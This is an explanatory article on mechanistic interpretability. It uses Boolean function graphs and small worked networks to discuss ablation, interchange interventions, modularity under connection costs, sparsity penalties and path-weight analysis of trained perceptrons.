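# Boolean function graphs as test tasks for how neural networks represent and reuse computation

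## Boolean functions, function graphs and the logic of the test

A Boolean function takes bits (each 0 or 1) as input and returns bits. Researchers use Boolean functions as test tasks for artificial neural networks because they can draw each one as a diagram of logic gates. The diagram shows in advance which intermediate results a network might compute and where it might reuse one. They then train a network on the function and compare its internal computations with the diagram. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

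The comparison matters because nobody writes the algorithm that a neural network ends up using. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers on the connections between its units, until the outputs are correct. Correct outputs alone are not enough to determine how the network computes them.

### Functions and their graphs

The simplest description of a Boolean function is its truth table, which lists the output for every possible input. The table for a function of n bits has 2ⁿ rows, so a three-bit function has eight. The table specifies what the function does but not how to compute it. Describing the computation requires a graph, and *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) provides a workable vocabulary for such graphs.

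A function graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows, with no loops. Input nodes have no incoming arrows, and output nodes have no outgoing ones. Each gate node applies one operation to the bits that reach it: AND gives 1 when all of them are 1, OR gives 1 when at least one is, and the identity gate copies its input. Arrows can negate the bits they carry, which takes the place of a NOT gate.

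A sub-function is a group of nodes that together compute one intermediate result, with many connections inside the group and few to the rest of the graph. Two sub-functions are input-separable when their incoming arrows start from non-overlapping sets of nodes, as with x1 AND x2 on one side and x3 AND x4 on the other. A sub-function is reused when it has two or more outgoing arrows. This is reuse of a result already computed from particular inputs, whereas operation reuse means applying the same operation to new inputs. Patil and colleagues point out that an ordinary network has to learn the operation again for each new set of inputs because its wiring is fixed.

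A small example has three inputs, two outputs and one intermediate result, g:

- g = x1 AND x2
- y1 = g OR x3
- y2 = g AND NOT x3

| x1 | x2 | x3 | g | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Arrows run from g to the gates for both outputs, so g counts as reused. Training uses only the three inputs and the two correct outputs, not the g column.

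### Gates made of units

The simplest network to train on such a table is a multilayer perceptron, whose units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged.

ReLU units can act as exact logic gates, and *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) gives the formulas. AND is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Otherwise the sum is 0 or −1, so the output is 0. For an AND of k inputs, the constant becomes −(k − 1). NOT is ReLU(1 − x). OR takes two steps, since ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) gives 1 only when both inputs are 0, and a NOT reverses the result. Negation on an arrow needs no extra unit. For example, g AND NOT x3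 is ReLU(g − x3).

So a perceptron can implement the example graph gate by gate. But Bates sets these weights by hand, and training may not find them. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) describes networks trained on complete truth tables and observes that the units of a standard perceptron typically take more than two values across the table, so a trained unit is often not strictly a gate.

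### One truth table, several graphs

The same two outputs also have this graph:

- y1 = (x1 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x3)
- y2 = x1 AND (x2 AND NOT x3)

It gives the same output as the first graph on all eight rows, but none of its gates computes x1 AND x2. If every gate has two inputs and negations on arrows don't count as gates, the first graph takes three gates and this one takes five.

Training, or some added pressure toward small networks, might favour the three-gate graph over the five-gate one, but in this example that would not guarantee that g appears. Another three-gate graph computes y2 as in the five-gate graph and sets y1 = y2 OR x3. It reproduces the table without computing g, and the result it reuses is y2.

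The tie survives the move from gates to units. Suppose an output counts as 1 when its weighted sum exceeds 0.5. Then two small perceptrons both solve the task:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | g = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1) |
| Second hidden unit | copy of x3 | copy of x3 |
| y1 is 1 when | g + x3 > 0.5 | h + x3 > 0.5 |
| y2 is 1 when | g − x3 > 0.5 | h > 0.5 |

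Networks A and B both have two hidden units (units between input and output) and seven connections. Network A computes g, but network B does not. No later layer could reconstruct g from B's hidden units, because they take identical values for the inputs (0,1,1) and (1,1,1), although g is 0 for one and 1 for the other.

The target graph is the graph the experimenter used to define the task, and the learned mechanism is the computation the trained network carries out. Many mechanisms can produce the outputs that the target graph specifies. Patil and colleagues draw one Boolean function as several graphs with different numbers of levels, and the structure their method recovered varied with the network's depth.

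Modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face, is a less contrived case. A person might do this with simple carries. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later work found that other training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism, and that both could exist in one network. The paper argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the variants, so whether two mechanisms count as different depends partly on how coarse a description one accepts.

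### Reading weights, switching parts off, swapping values

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network's computation whose components jointly contribute to a behaviour. Researchers who propose a circuit as the part responsible for a behaviour usually claim that it would suffice by itself. They can check this claim in several ways, and networks A and B show how much each check can establish.

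A structural check looks at the weights. It easily distinguishes these two networks because network B has a connection with weight −1 from x3 to the first hidden unit and network A has no such connection. In a trained network, every unit normally has a non-zero weight to every unit in the next layer, so the researcher has to decide which weights are small enough to ignore. The researcher can also remove weak connections while trying to preserve accuracy, which is called pruning.

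Ablation means switching off part of a network and recording what changes. Setting g to 0 in network A makes y1 equal to x3 and y2 equal to 0 on every row, so the outputs depend on g. Setting h to 0 in network B gives these same outputs on all eight rows, so ablation shows that a unit matters but not what it computes.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran into this on a much larger scale. They simulated the processor from an old Atari games console, a chip that engineers understand completely, and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games they tried, and removing any of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing any of a few others stopped only one game, which at face value would make them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call that reading grossly misleading, because the transistors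 implement simple functions such as adders and are not specific to any game.

Ablation can also miss a part that the network uses. If two units both computed g and either was enough to produce the outputs, the researcher could delete one and see no change. In the reverse test, the researcher keeps only the proposed circuit active and checks whether the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues warn that strict necessity and sufficiency are both hard to establish when a network has redundant routes to the same answer.

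In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces an internal value with the one it takes on another input, the source. This is a stricter test than damaging the network, because the proposed explanation has to predict the new output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. If the network adds the first two and then the third, running it on (1,2,3) with the intermediate sum from (4,5,6) should return 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They prefer this to probing, in which a small classifier learns to read a value off the hidden units, because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses.

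In the Boolean example, g and both outputs are 1 on the base input (1,1,0). On the source input (0,1,0), g is 0. When that 0 replaces the value of g in the base run, the target graph gives y1 = 0 OR 0 = 0 and y2 = 0 AND NOT 0 = 0, so both outputs should fall from 1 to 0. If they fall together, that is evidence of reuse, because in a network with a separate copy of g for each output, swapping one copy would change only one output.

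Network A passes, and so does network B, because h is also 0 on the source. A swap with (0,1,0) as the base and (1,1,1) as the source distinguishes them. In the target graph, g is 1 on this source, so both outputs should change to 1. In network B, h is 0 on this source, so the outputs don't change.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs before they accept the explanation. Eight inputs make 64 ordered pairs, few enough to test them all. Network A passes all 64. Network B passes 56, or 87.5 percent, without ever computing g, so it would be wrong to read its score as near-success.

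A swap can fail even when the network represents the variable being tested, because researchers may have looked for it in the wrong place. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a tiny network that computes AND perfectly but mixes its two inputs across two hidden units, like a chart whose axes have been turned by 20 degrees. The interchange test fails when researchers treat each hidden unit as holding one input, but it passes every time when they turn the axes back and swap values along the new directions. The search is harder in larger networks, which can represent more features than they have units by spreading the features across units, a condition called superposition.

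### Why researchers want a known answer

An ordinary trained network has no known correct explanation against which to check an interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that a faithful explanation is often hard to tell from a merely plausible one. Carelessness is only part of the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods, including probing and circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social emotion in a dead salmon. Comparing every result with a randomised network catches some of these errors, but the paper calls that a low bar.

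A test with a known answer can reveal failures that other measures miss. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that tries to rewrite a network's activity as a combination of separate features, on data whose true features were known. In the more realistic of two settings, all four versions of the tool explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the best recovered 43 percent. Without knowing the true features, researchers would probably have taken the 71 percent as success.

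Boolean targets supply part of such a list with little effort, because the researcher can work out g for every input and predict the result of every swap. The format also covers a wide range of functions. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that any function a computer can work out efficiently has a graph of this general kind, with a manageable number of pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. They add that having such a graph does not make a function learnable from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some families of small Boolean circuits are infeasible to learn that way.

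However, the researcher knows only the target graph in advance, not the mechanism the trained network uses. If a method finds no g in the network, the network may resemble B, or the method may have missed a g that is there, and the researcher can't tell which from the target graph. The researcher can know the mechanism as well only if someone builds it in, for instance by choosing the weights by hand, as Bates does.

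## Networks that become modular when connections cost something

One early test task with known parts uses an artificial retina, a grid of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The patterns that count as an object differ slightly between the two sides. In the AND version of the task, a network should answer yes only if both sides contain an object. In the OR version, one side is enough. The target graph has one sub-function for each side and a final gate that combines their answers. The two sub-functions are input-separable because they share no pixels, and neither counts as reused because each feeds only the final gate. Eight pixels allow 256 patterns, so experimenters can test a network on all of them.

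Kashtan and Alon evolved networks on this task in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005). Their program kept a population of networks and, over many generations, copied the more accurate ones with random changes. When the goal kept switching between the AND and OR versions, the networks became modular, meaning that they split into groups of units with many connections inside each group and few between groups. The networks did not become modular under a fixed goal. The proposed explanation is that a network with separate left and right halves can adapt to a switch by changing only its last gate.

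### The retina with a price on wiring

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, pointed out that nobody knows how often natural environments change in this way. They instead kept the goal fixed, on the AND version, and compared two conditions. In one, selection rewarded only correct answers. In the other, it also penalised wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The penalty affected selection only a quarter of the time, so accuracy still mattered more. They ran each condition 50 times, with 1,000 networks in the population and 25,000 generations per run.

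Their modularity score, Q, is the share of a network's connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the connections were random, using the division into groups that makes this difference largest. Splitting a network into two equal halves with no connections between them would score 0.5, because all the connections are inside the halves and only half would be expected there by chance.

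| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Runs with left and right pixels in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that answers the left question perfectly and another that answers the right | 0% | 39% |

The last row comes closest to a comparison with the target graph, since Q depends only on the wiring. Even with the connection cost, most runs lacked such a pair of units. Q also rose, though less than on the retina task, on a control task with no separate parts, in which the network had to answer whether any four pixels were on. A high Q alone is therefore not enough to show that a network has found the parts of its task.

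Networks still became modular when Clune and colleagues shuffled the pixel positions, with a median Q of 0.35 and perfect median accuracy. This test matters because the left pixels sit next to each other, so a penalty on connection length might group them whatever the task required. Penalizing the number of connections rather than their length gave similar results. Making random changes ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modular networks, so modularity required selection for a low penalty, not just a drift toward fewer connections.

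They then searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect networks throughout the range, including many with high cost and low modularity. Selection for accuracy alone therefore does not favor modular networks. The perfect networks tended to be modular only when connection cost was low. The modular networks also adapted faster. After a switch from AND to OR, networks evolved with a connection cost solved the new task in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks evolved without one.

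### Nested logic

The retina has only one level of sub-functions below its final gate. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, added another level with this function, where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

y = [(x1 AND x2) XOR (x3 AND x4)] AND [(x5 AND x6) XOR (x7 AND x8)]

They ran 30 trials with a connection cost and 30 without. Final accuracy was similar, but the networks with a cost reached a solution in fewer generations. The networks' mechanisms differed much more. Networks without the cost tended to mix all eight inputs in the first layer, while those with it were more modular and computed significantly more of the intermediate gates.

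Mengistu and colleagues counted a gate as computed if some threshold on a unit's output, or on the summed output of several units in a layer, separated the gate's 1s from its 0s on all 256 inputs. This test is stricter than requiring a probe to be right most of the time, but a gate can pass it even if the rest of the network doesn't use its value. In networks with so few connections, an unused value would at least require extra connections, which are penalized.

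In a further condition, selection favoured accurate networks with low connection cost and a *low* modularity score (Q). These networks were no more modular than those evolved for accuracy alone, yet they computed more of the gates. So Q can be low even when a network computes a sub-function, just as it can rise on a task that has none.

### Five rules in one network

These evolved networks had whole-number weights and at most a few dozen units. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) asked a similar question about a larger perceptron in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

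The network takes two seven-bit numbers, a and b, as input. It has three layers of 300 ReLU units, followed by 35 outputs, seven for each of five rules: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The seven outputs for each rule represent the last seven bits of the result, so every output bit is a Boolean function of the 14 input bits. The network could reuse a + b as a sub-function, since it is both an answer and a step toward a(a + b). But a(a + b) equals a² + ab, so the network could equally well reuse a² and ab.

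Shi and colleagues added a penalty on the average absolute size of the weights, known as an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero or close to it. A network with few non-zero weights is called sparse. They trained 30 networks at each penalty strength and analysed them in these steps:

1. Set a single weight to zero and measure the average squared change in each rule's seven outputs. Restore the weight and repeat for all 194,700 weights.
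2. For one rule, select the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect is practically nil.
3. Set all the other weights to zero at once and test what remains on all five rules.

Step 3 tests whether the selected weights are enough by themselves, together with the constants that each unit adds, which stayed in place.

A subnetwork retained for one rule kept much of the full network's accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others. In a side experiment with three networks, the retained subnetworks reached 95 percent of the full network's accuracy on average. Subnetworks retained for two or more rules behaved the same way. Without the penalty, subnetworks with a quarter of the weights preserved the chosen rule only partly. At penalty strength 1, subnetworks of about the same size did substantially better. At strength 5, they were much smaller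 and still came close to the full network's accuracy. The smallest subnetwork for a(a + b) in the whole set had about 1.1 percent of the weights.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. They give the share of correct bits, not of fully correct answers, and some bits are easy to guess. For example, the second-lowest bit of a square is always 0. Shi and colleagues also used the same examples to choose the weights and to test the subnetworks, so the results don't show how well the subnetworks would do on new examples.

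### How specialized the weights became

A separate score measures how far each weight serves a single rule. For each selected weight, let p₁ to p₅ be the shares of its total effect that fall on the five rules, after adjusting for the size of each rule's outputs. The weight's score is

z = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

This gives 0 if the weight affects all five rules equally and 1 if it affects only one. A weight that serves two rules equally scores 0.375. The score for a layer is the average over its weights, with more influential weights counting for more. After 5,000 passes through the training data, the medians for the weights leading into the third and last hidden layer were:

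| Penalty strength | Specialization score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

The strengths are shown at five times the coefficient in the training formula. A weight would score 0.88 if about 95 percent of its effect were on one rule. At strength 5, the score was 0.52 after 1,000 passes, so much of the specialization developed later in training.

The weights into the first hidden layer stayed much less specialized, which is consistent with all five rules using the same 14 bits. Being close to the separate outputs doesn't alone explain why the late weights specialized more, because without a penalty the first and last hidden layers both scored 0.28.

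The type of penalty also mattered. At strength 5, an L2 penalty, which is based on the squares of the weights instead of their absolute sizes, left larger subnetworks than L1, with lower accuracy on their own rules and less specialization in the later layers. This is because L1 penalizes splitting a signal across connections more than L2 does. For example, a network might carry a signal through one connection of weight 1 or two of weight 0.71 each. The squares add up to about 1 either way, but the absolute sizes add up to 1.42 when the signal is split, compared with 1 for the single connection.

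Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, make the same point about L2 in general form: mixing separate streams of information adds nothing to the penalty. They trained networks on four unrelated functions, each with its own input, using real numbers rather than bits. Ordinary gradient descent mixed the four streams. So did adding noise of a constant size to the hidden units, which they show is equivalent to an L2 penalty in a network with one hidden layer. Noise that grew with a unit's activity separated the streams, but stronger noise also made the networks less accurate.

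Shi and colleagues gave the L1 and L2 penalties the same nominal strength, but for a weight of 0.01 the absolute value is a hundred times the square. Some of the difference in their results could therefore come from L2 being the weaker penalty. The result of Qian and colleagues suggests that strengthening L2 would not eliminate the difference.

### Logic rules, and a rule rebuilt from parts

Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with five logic rules in place of arithmetic. The network received two seven-bit patterns and had to produce their bitwise AND, OR and XOR, the NOT of the first pattern, and a copy of the first. Across 30 networks, the subnetwork for a rule again did better on that rule than on the others. They found the same result when they presented the numbers as pictures of handwritten digits, and in 23 runs of a very small transformer on the arithmetic rules.

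The logic variant is a weaker test than it sounds. Each input bit is 1 with probability 0.3, so the AND of two bits is 1 9 percent of the time. A subnetwork that always answered 0 would therefore get 91 percent of the AND bits right. The network could also build XOR from AND and OR, since XOR is 1 exactly when OR is 1 and AND is 0. High accuracy in an XOR subnetwork doesn't show whether it computes XOR this way.

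The last experiment comes closest to reuse. Shi and colleagues took the subnetworks for addition, multiplication and squaring from one trained network and connected them by hand, without further training. In one arrangement, they rounded the addition subnetwork's outputs for a + b to bits and fed them to the multiplication subnetwork, which multiplied the result by a. In the other, the squaring and multiplication subnetworks computed a² and ab, and the addition subnetwork added them. Both arrangements recovered much of the full network's accuracy on a(a + b), and at strengths 5 and 10 they matched or exceeded it.

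The extracted parts work on intermediate results as well as on the original inputs. This is a stronger finding than retention alone, because a subnetwork that had merely kept some useful correlations would probably fail once its inputs came from another subnetwork. But the experimenters supplied the connections. The trained network has its own way of computing a(a + b), and the experiment doesn't show whether it first computes a + b, a² and ab, or neither. The hand-built version sometimes did better, which is a hint that the network's own method was different. An interchange intervention on a suspected internal sum would test this more directly. Rebuilding also worked without a penalty, though with much larger subnetworks, so usable parts do not depend on sparsity.

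### Does sparsity reveal the mechanism or change it?

Most of the evidence suggests that a connection penalty does more than remove unneeded connections around parts of the target that every trained network already has. Among the retina networks evolved for accuracy alone, none had units that perfectly computed the answers to the left and right questions. Networks with perfect accuracy existed at every level of connection cost, so selection for lower cost had real alternatives to act on. In the gradient descent experiments, the penalty acted throughout training, while the weights were still changing.

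Nearly all these tests, however, examine only individual weights, single units or simple sums of units. They can miss a variable that a network holds in a mixture of units, as the tiny AND network of Geiger, Wu and colleagues showed. An unpenalised network might compute "object on the left" in such a mixture. The penalty would then have changed where the network stores the value, but not the algorithm it uses.

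Some of the rise in structural scores is unrelated to the task. Mengistu and colleagues generated random networks that had not evolved to perform any task, and those with lower connection costs were more modular on average. Song (2025), in *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Weight-Tied Recurrent Computation*, ran a similar control on a network in which every hidden unit connects to every other. Song measured how far information flows in one direction, on a scale where 1 means no backward flow. Keeping only the largest half of the weights while the network learned XOR raised the score by 0.116 on average. The same pruning raised it by 0.039 in an untrained network, so about a third of the effect needed no learning. Random pruning raised it by 0.243 in the network that learned XOR and by 0.170 in the untrained one. Attributing a sparse network's structure to the task therefore requires comparing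 it with a sparse, untrained network.

Even when a penalty does change the mechanism, the network may not follow the target graph. Networks A and B, the two small perceptrons for the same three-input task, have the same number of connections, and the absolute values of their weights sum to 7 in both. Neither a penalty per connection nor an L1 penalty would therefore favour network A, which computes g, over network B, which doesn't. On the retina task, the solutions with low penalties happened to follow the experimenter's division.

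None of this is a problem for someone who wants to build a network that is easier to take apart, and L1 looks like a better tool for that than L2. But the results are much weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because the penalised network may have learned a different mechanism than it would have without the penalty. To learn about ordinary networks, researchers need to train networks without the penalty, then examine them directly or prune them.

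## Whether ordinary training leaves sub-functions visible in the weights

Patil and colleagues wanted to know whether the sub-functions of the target graph are visible in the weights alone. They examined perceptrons after ordinary training, then pruned them and examined them again. The training included a weak L2 penalty but no L1 penalty or other penalty on connections, so little in it favoured a sparse network.

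### Training on every row

Patil and colleagues trained on the complete truth table, adding fresh Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.1), to the inputs at each iteration. A network might receive 0.93 where the table has 1, so even a small table (16 rows for four inputs) yields an endless supply of slightly different examples. The hidden units were ReLUs, and a sigmoid kept each output between 0 and 1. The training error was the cross-entropy of each output bit, which is large when the network is confident and wrong. The optimizer was Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, with an L2 coefficient of 0.0001.

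The validation data were the training rows without the noise, and the networks had to get all of them right. The networks had already seen every row, so a perfect score doesn't test generalization. A network that acts as a lookup table, with one hidden unit for each of the 16 rows, would pass. Finding a shared intermediate result might have helped if the networks had needed to fill in missing rows.

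One advantage of the complete table is that all the networks that pass compute the same Boolean function, so differences between their weights can't come from some having learned the task less well.

### Two halves that should not mix

The first target graph has four inputs and four outputs. Outputs y1 and y2 depend only on x1 and x2, and y3 and y4 depend only on x3 and x4. The graph therefore has no path from x1 to y3, but an ordinary perceptron has many because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A perceptron with one hidden layer of 24 units has 24 such paths, and one with three hidden layers of 48 units each has 110,592.

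Since the paths are always there, Patil and colleagues measured how strong they were. The path weight from input i to output j is

π(i, j) = the sum, over all paths from i to j, of the product of the absolute weights along the path

If one path has weights 0.5 and 2 and another has weights −1 and 0.3, the path weight is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. In a network that keeps the halves apart, path weights between the halves should be much smaller than those within them. For each half, a statistical test compared the four path weights from its inputs to the other half's outputs with the four from its inputs to its own outputs. A network counted as separated if the path weights to the other half were significantly lower for both halves.

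Patil and colleagues tried nine networks, with one, two or three hidden layers and widths of 24, 36 or 48. All three networks with a single hidden layer passed, and all six deeper ones failed. They conclude that standard training does not give networks the structure of the task.

That conclusion is fair about path weights, but the test is crude. It compares four numbers with four others, and the numbers aren't independent because paths share weights. Not finding a significant difference also isn't evidence that there is none.

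Depth makes the contrast between within-group and cross-group path weights harder to see, even when every layer separates the groups equally well. Suppose the units in each layer fall into a left group and a right group of equal size, with weights of size 1 within each group and 0.2 across. The cross-group path weight is then 38 percent of the within-group path weight with one hidden layer, 54 percent with two, and 67 percent with three. The ratio rises because each extra layer gives paths another chance to cross between groups, and the measure adds up all the crossings. This effect alone could explain some of the difference between shallow and deep networks.

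### Paths that cancel

The bigger problem is that path weight ignores sign. If two hidden units both copy x1 and an output adds the first and subtracts the second, the two paths have products +1 and −1. These cancel, so x1 has no effect on the output, but the path weight is 2.

This can happen in a network that does something useful, too. The following network returns x1 as output A and x3 as output B, so its two outputs are as separate as they could be:

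- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x3)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x3 + 1)
- A = 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 − 0.5
- B = 0.5·h1 − 0.5·h2 + 0.5

| Path | Product through h1 | Product through h2 | Signed sum | Path weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to A | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 to A | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 to B | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 to B | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 1 |

All four path weights are equal, so the test would find no separation here. An L2 penalty would do little to discourage this mixed solution, because it barely penalizes splitting a signal. After rescaling, the squares of the eight weights add up to 4, the same as in a direct network, which copies each input along its own path, though the constants would add slightly to the mixed network's penalty. An L1 penalty would favour the direct network.

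Something similar must happen in the deeper networks that failed the test, because they got every row right. Their answers therefore don't depend on the wrong inputs. For example, flipping x1 never changes their answer for y3 or y4. Their large cross-path weights either cancel or have effects too small to push an output across the threshold between 0 and 1.

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact relation between paths and outputs. In a ReLU network, an output before the sigmoid is a sum over the paths whose units are all active on the given input. Each path contributes the value of its input times the *signed* product of its weights. (Constants add paths that start at hidden units.) The sum of absolute products limits how far the output can move when the inputs change. So a path weight of zero proves that an output ignores an input,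 and a very small one proves that it nearly does. A large path weight does not prove that the output depends on the input, because the limit can be far above the real effect.

Keeping the signs seems an obvious fix, and some evidence from ecology supports it. Researchers there have long used network weights to judge which variables matter. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, simulated data in which they knew the true importance of each variable. A method based on the raw connection weights, signs included, produced rankings with an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. The worst was Garson's algorithm, which uses absolute weights and was then the most common method in the field.

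But signed sums fail on Boolean functions as simple as XOR. The network

y = ReLU(x1 − x3) + ReLU(x3 − x1)

computes x1 XOR x3. The two paths from x1 have products +1 and −1, which sum to 0, and yet y plainly depends on x1. The paths don't cancel because they are never active at the same time. Here the absolute sum gives the better answer, and in the mixed network the signed sum did. To know which case one is in, one has to know which units are active on which inputs, and that means running the network instead of just reading its weights.

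### Mixed units, separate functions

In the mixed network, both hidden units serve both outputs. Switching off h1 damages both A and B, so ablating single units would also make the two functions look entangled. The functions can be separated only along other directions, with h1 + h2 carrying x1 and h1 − h2 carrying x3. The variables in the tiny AND network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues built also lay at an angle to its units.

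Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found modular structure in networks that were not designed to be modular. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence and carry hidden values from one step to the next, on 11 cognitive tasks. They then took two tasks with no computation in common, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

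The standard of evidence was a double dissociation, borrowed from the study of brain damage, which requires that removing one part impairs the first task but spares the second, and that removing another part does the reverse. Saha and colleagues scored how clearly they could achieve this using sets of whole units as the parts, then after rotating the axes of the hidden space, and then after applying a more general linear map. The last two columns of the table cover the rotation and the linear map, which need not keep the axes at right angles as a rotation does.

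| Type of hidden unit | Whole units | After a rotation | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

In the tanh networks, ablating sets of units chosen for their apparent specialization produced no dissociation between functions. Searching for a better assignment of units raised the score only to 0.08. The functions in the same networks were clearly separable when the experimenters divided the networks along different directions instead. A more flexible search has more chances to find a good division, which could inflate its score, but the scores were measured by ablation on held-out data rather than by how well the search fitted.

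The tanh result may not apply to the Boolean networks. In the softplus row, whole units already separated the tasks fairly well. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, which the perceptrons of Patil and colleagues used, so they may be closer to that case. The tanh result shows that a network without separate units can still have separate functions, but it doesn't establish that the deeper Boolean networks held their two halves in separate directions.

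Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, give a more general reason to test function directly. They used pruning to search trained models for subnetworks that carry out one subroutine of a larger task, and often found some they could ablate while the other subnetworks kept working.

### Sixteen outputs through a bottleneck

The second target graph of Patil and colleagues tests reuse. All four inputs feed each of three gates. Two further gates take only the results of those three, and each of the two is the only source for eight of the 16 outputs.

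A network that followed this graph could use only three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. To see how many units a trained network relies on, Patil and colleagues added up the absolute path products from each hidden unit to all the outputs and ranked the units by this sum. N90 is the smallest number of units that account for at least 90 percent of their layer's total. For example, if four units have path sums of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the total is 10. The top two units account for 8 and adding a third brings this to 9, so N90 is 3.

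In dense networks with two hidden layers, N90 was close to the full width of both layers and rose as the layers got wider. If 24 units carry equal shares, N90 is 22, so it can't be expected to match the width exactly. The networks did not need all those units, since Patil and colleagues also trained a network with three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second, and it learned the function well.

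So ordinary training spreads the computation over whatever units the network has. This doesn't show that the networks fail to reuse a sub-function, because N90 counts units regardless of what they compute. For example, a unit that computes g could be replaced with four copies whose incoming weights, outgoing weights and biases are half the original's. Each copy would pass on a quarter of the original signal, so together they would reproduce it exactly. N90 might then count four units instead of one, although the network would still compute the same g and use it for the same outputs.

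Spreading a result across several copies of a unit doesn't change the L2 penalty, so L2 training does little to concentrate the result in one unit when the network starts with dozens of random ones.

N90 can also change while the network's function stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 5 and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 leaves every output unchanged. The path weight from input to output also stays the same, because the two factors cancel in every product. But N90's paths start at the hidden unit, so they include only the outgoing factor. In the example with sums of 5, 3, 1 and 1, rescaling the first unit this way turns its 5 into a 1. The top three units then account for only 5 of the total of 6, so N90 rises from 3 to 4. The L2 penalty pushes a unit's incoming and outgoing weights toward balance, which probably keeps this effect small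 in practice.

### Pruning edges

Having failed to find the expected structure in most dense networks, Patil and colleagues turned to pruning. Their procedure for edges (the network's connections) goes as follows:

1. Train the dense network until it gets every validation row right.
2. Remove a small percentage of the edges, choosing those with the smallest absolute weights.
3. Train what remains for as many epochs as before, on the same learning-rate schedule.
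4. If the accuracy is as high as the dense network's, go back to step 2.
5. If it isn't, return to the last network that was accurate enough, halve the percentage and try again. Stop when the percentage amounts to less than one edge.

They tried starting percentages from 0.5 to 2.5 percent of the original edges and kept the sparsest resulting network, selecting only for sparsity and accuracy, not resemblance to the target graph. Lower learning rates tended to leave more edges than necessary, so what survives pruning depends partly on how well the training finds sparse solutions.

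On the task with two halves, edge-pruned networks passed the path-weight test, including architectures that had failed it when dense. These passes are stronger evidence than the dense networks' failures, because a small path weight limits how much an input can affect an output. If pruning removes every path from x1 to y3, x1 cannot affect y3, regardless of the signs of the weights.

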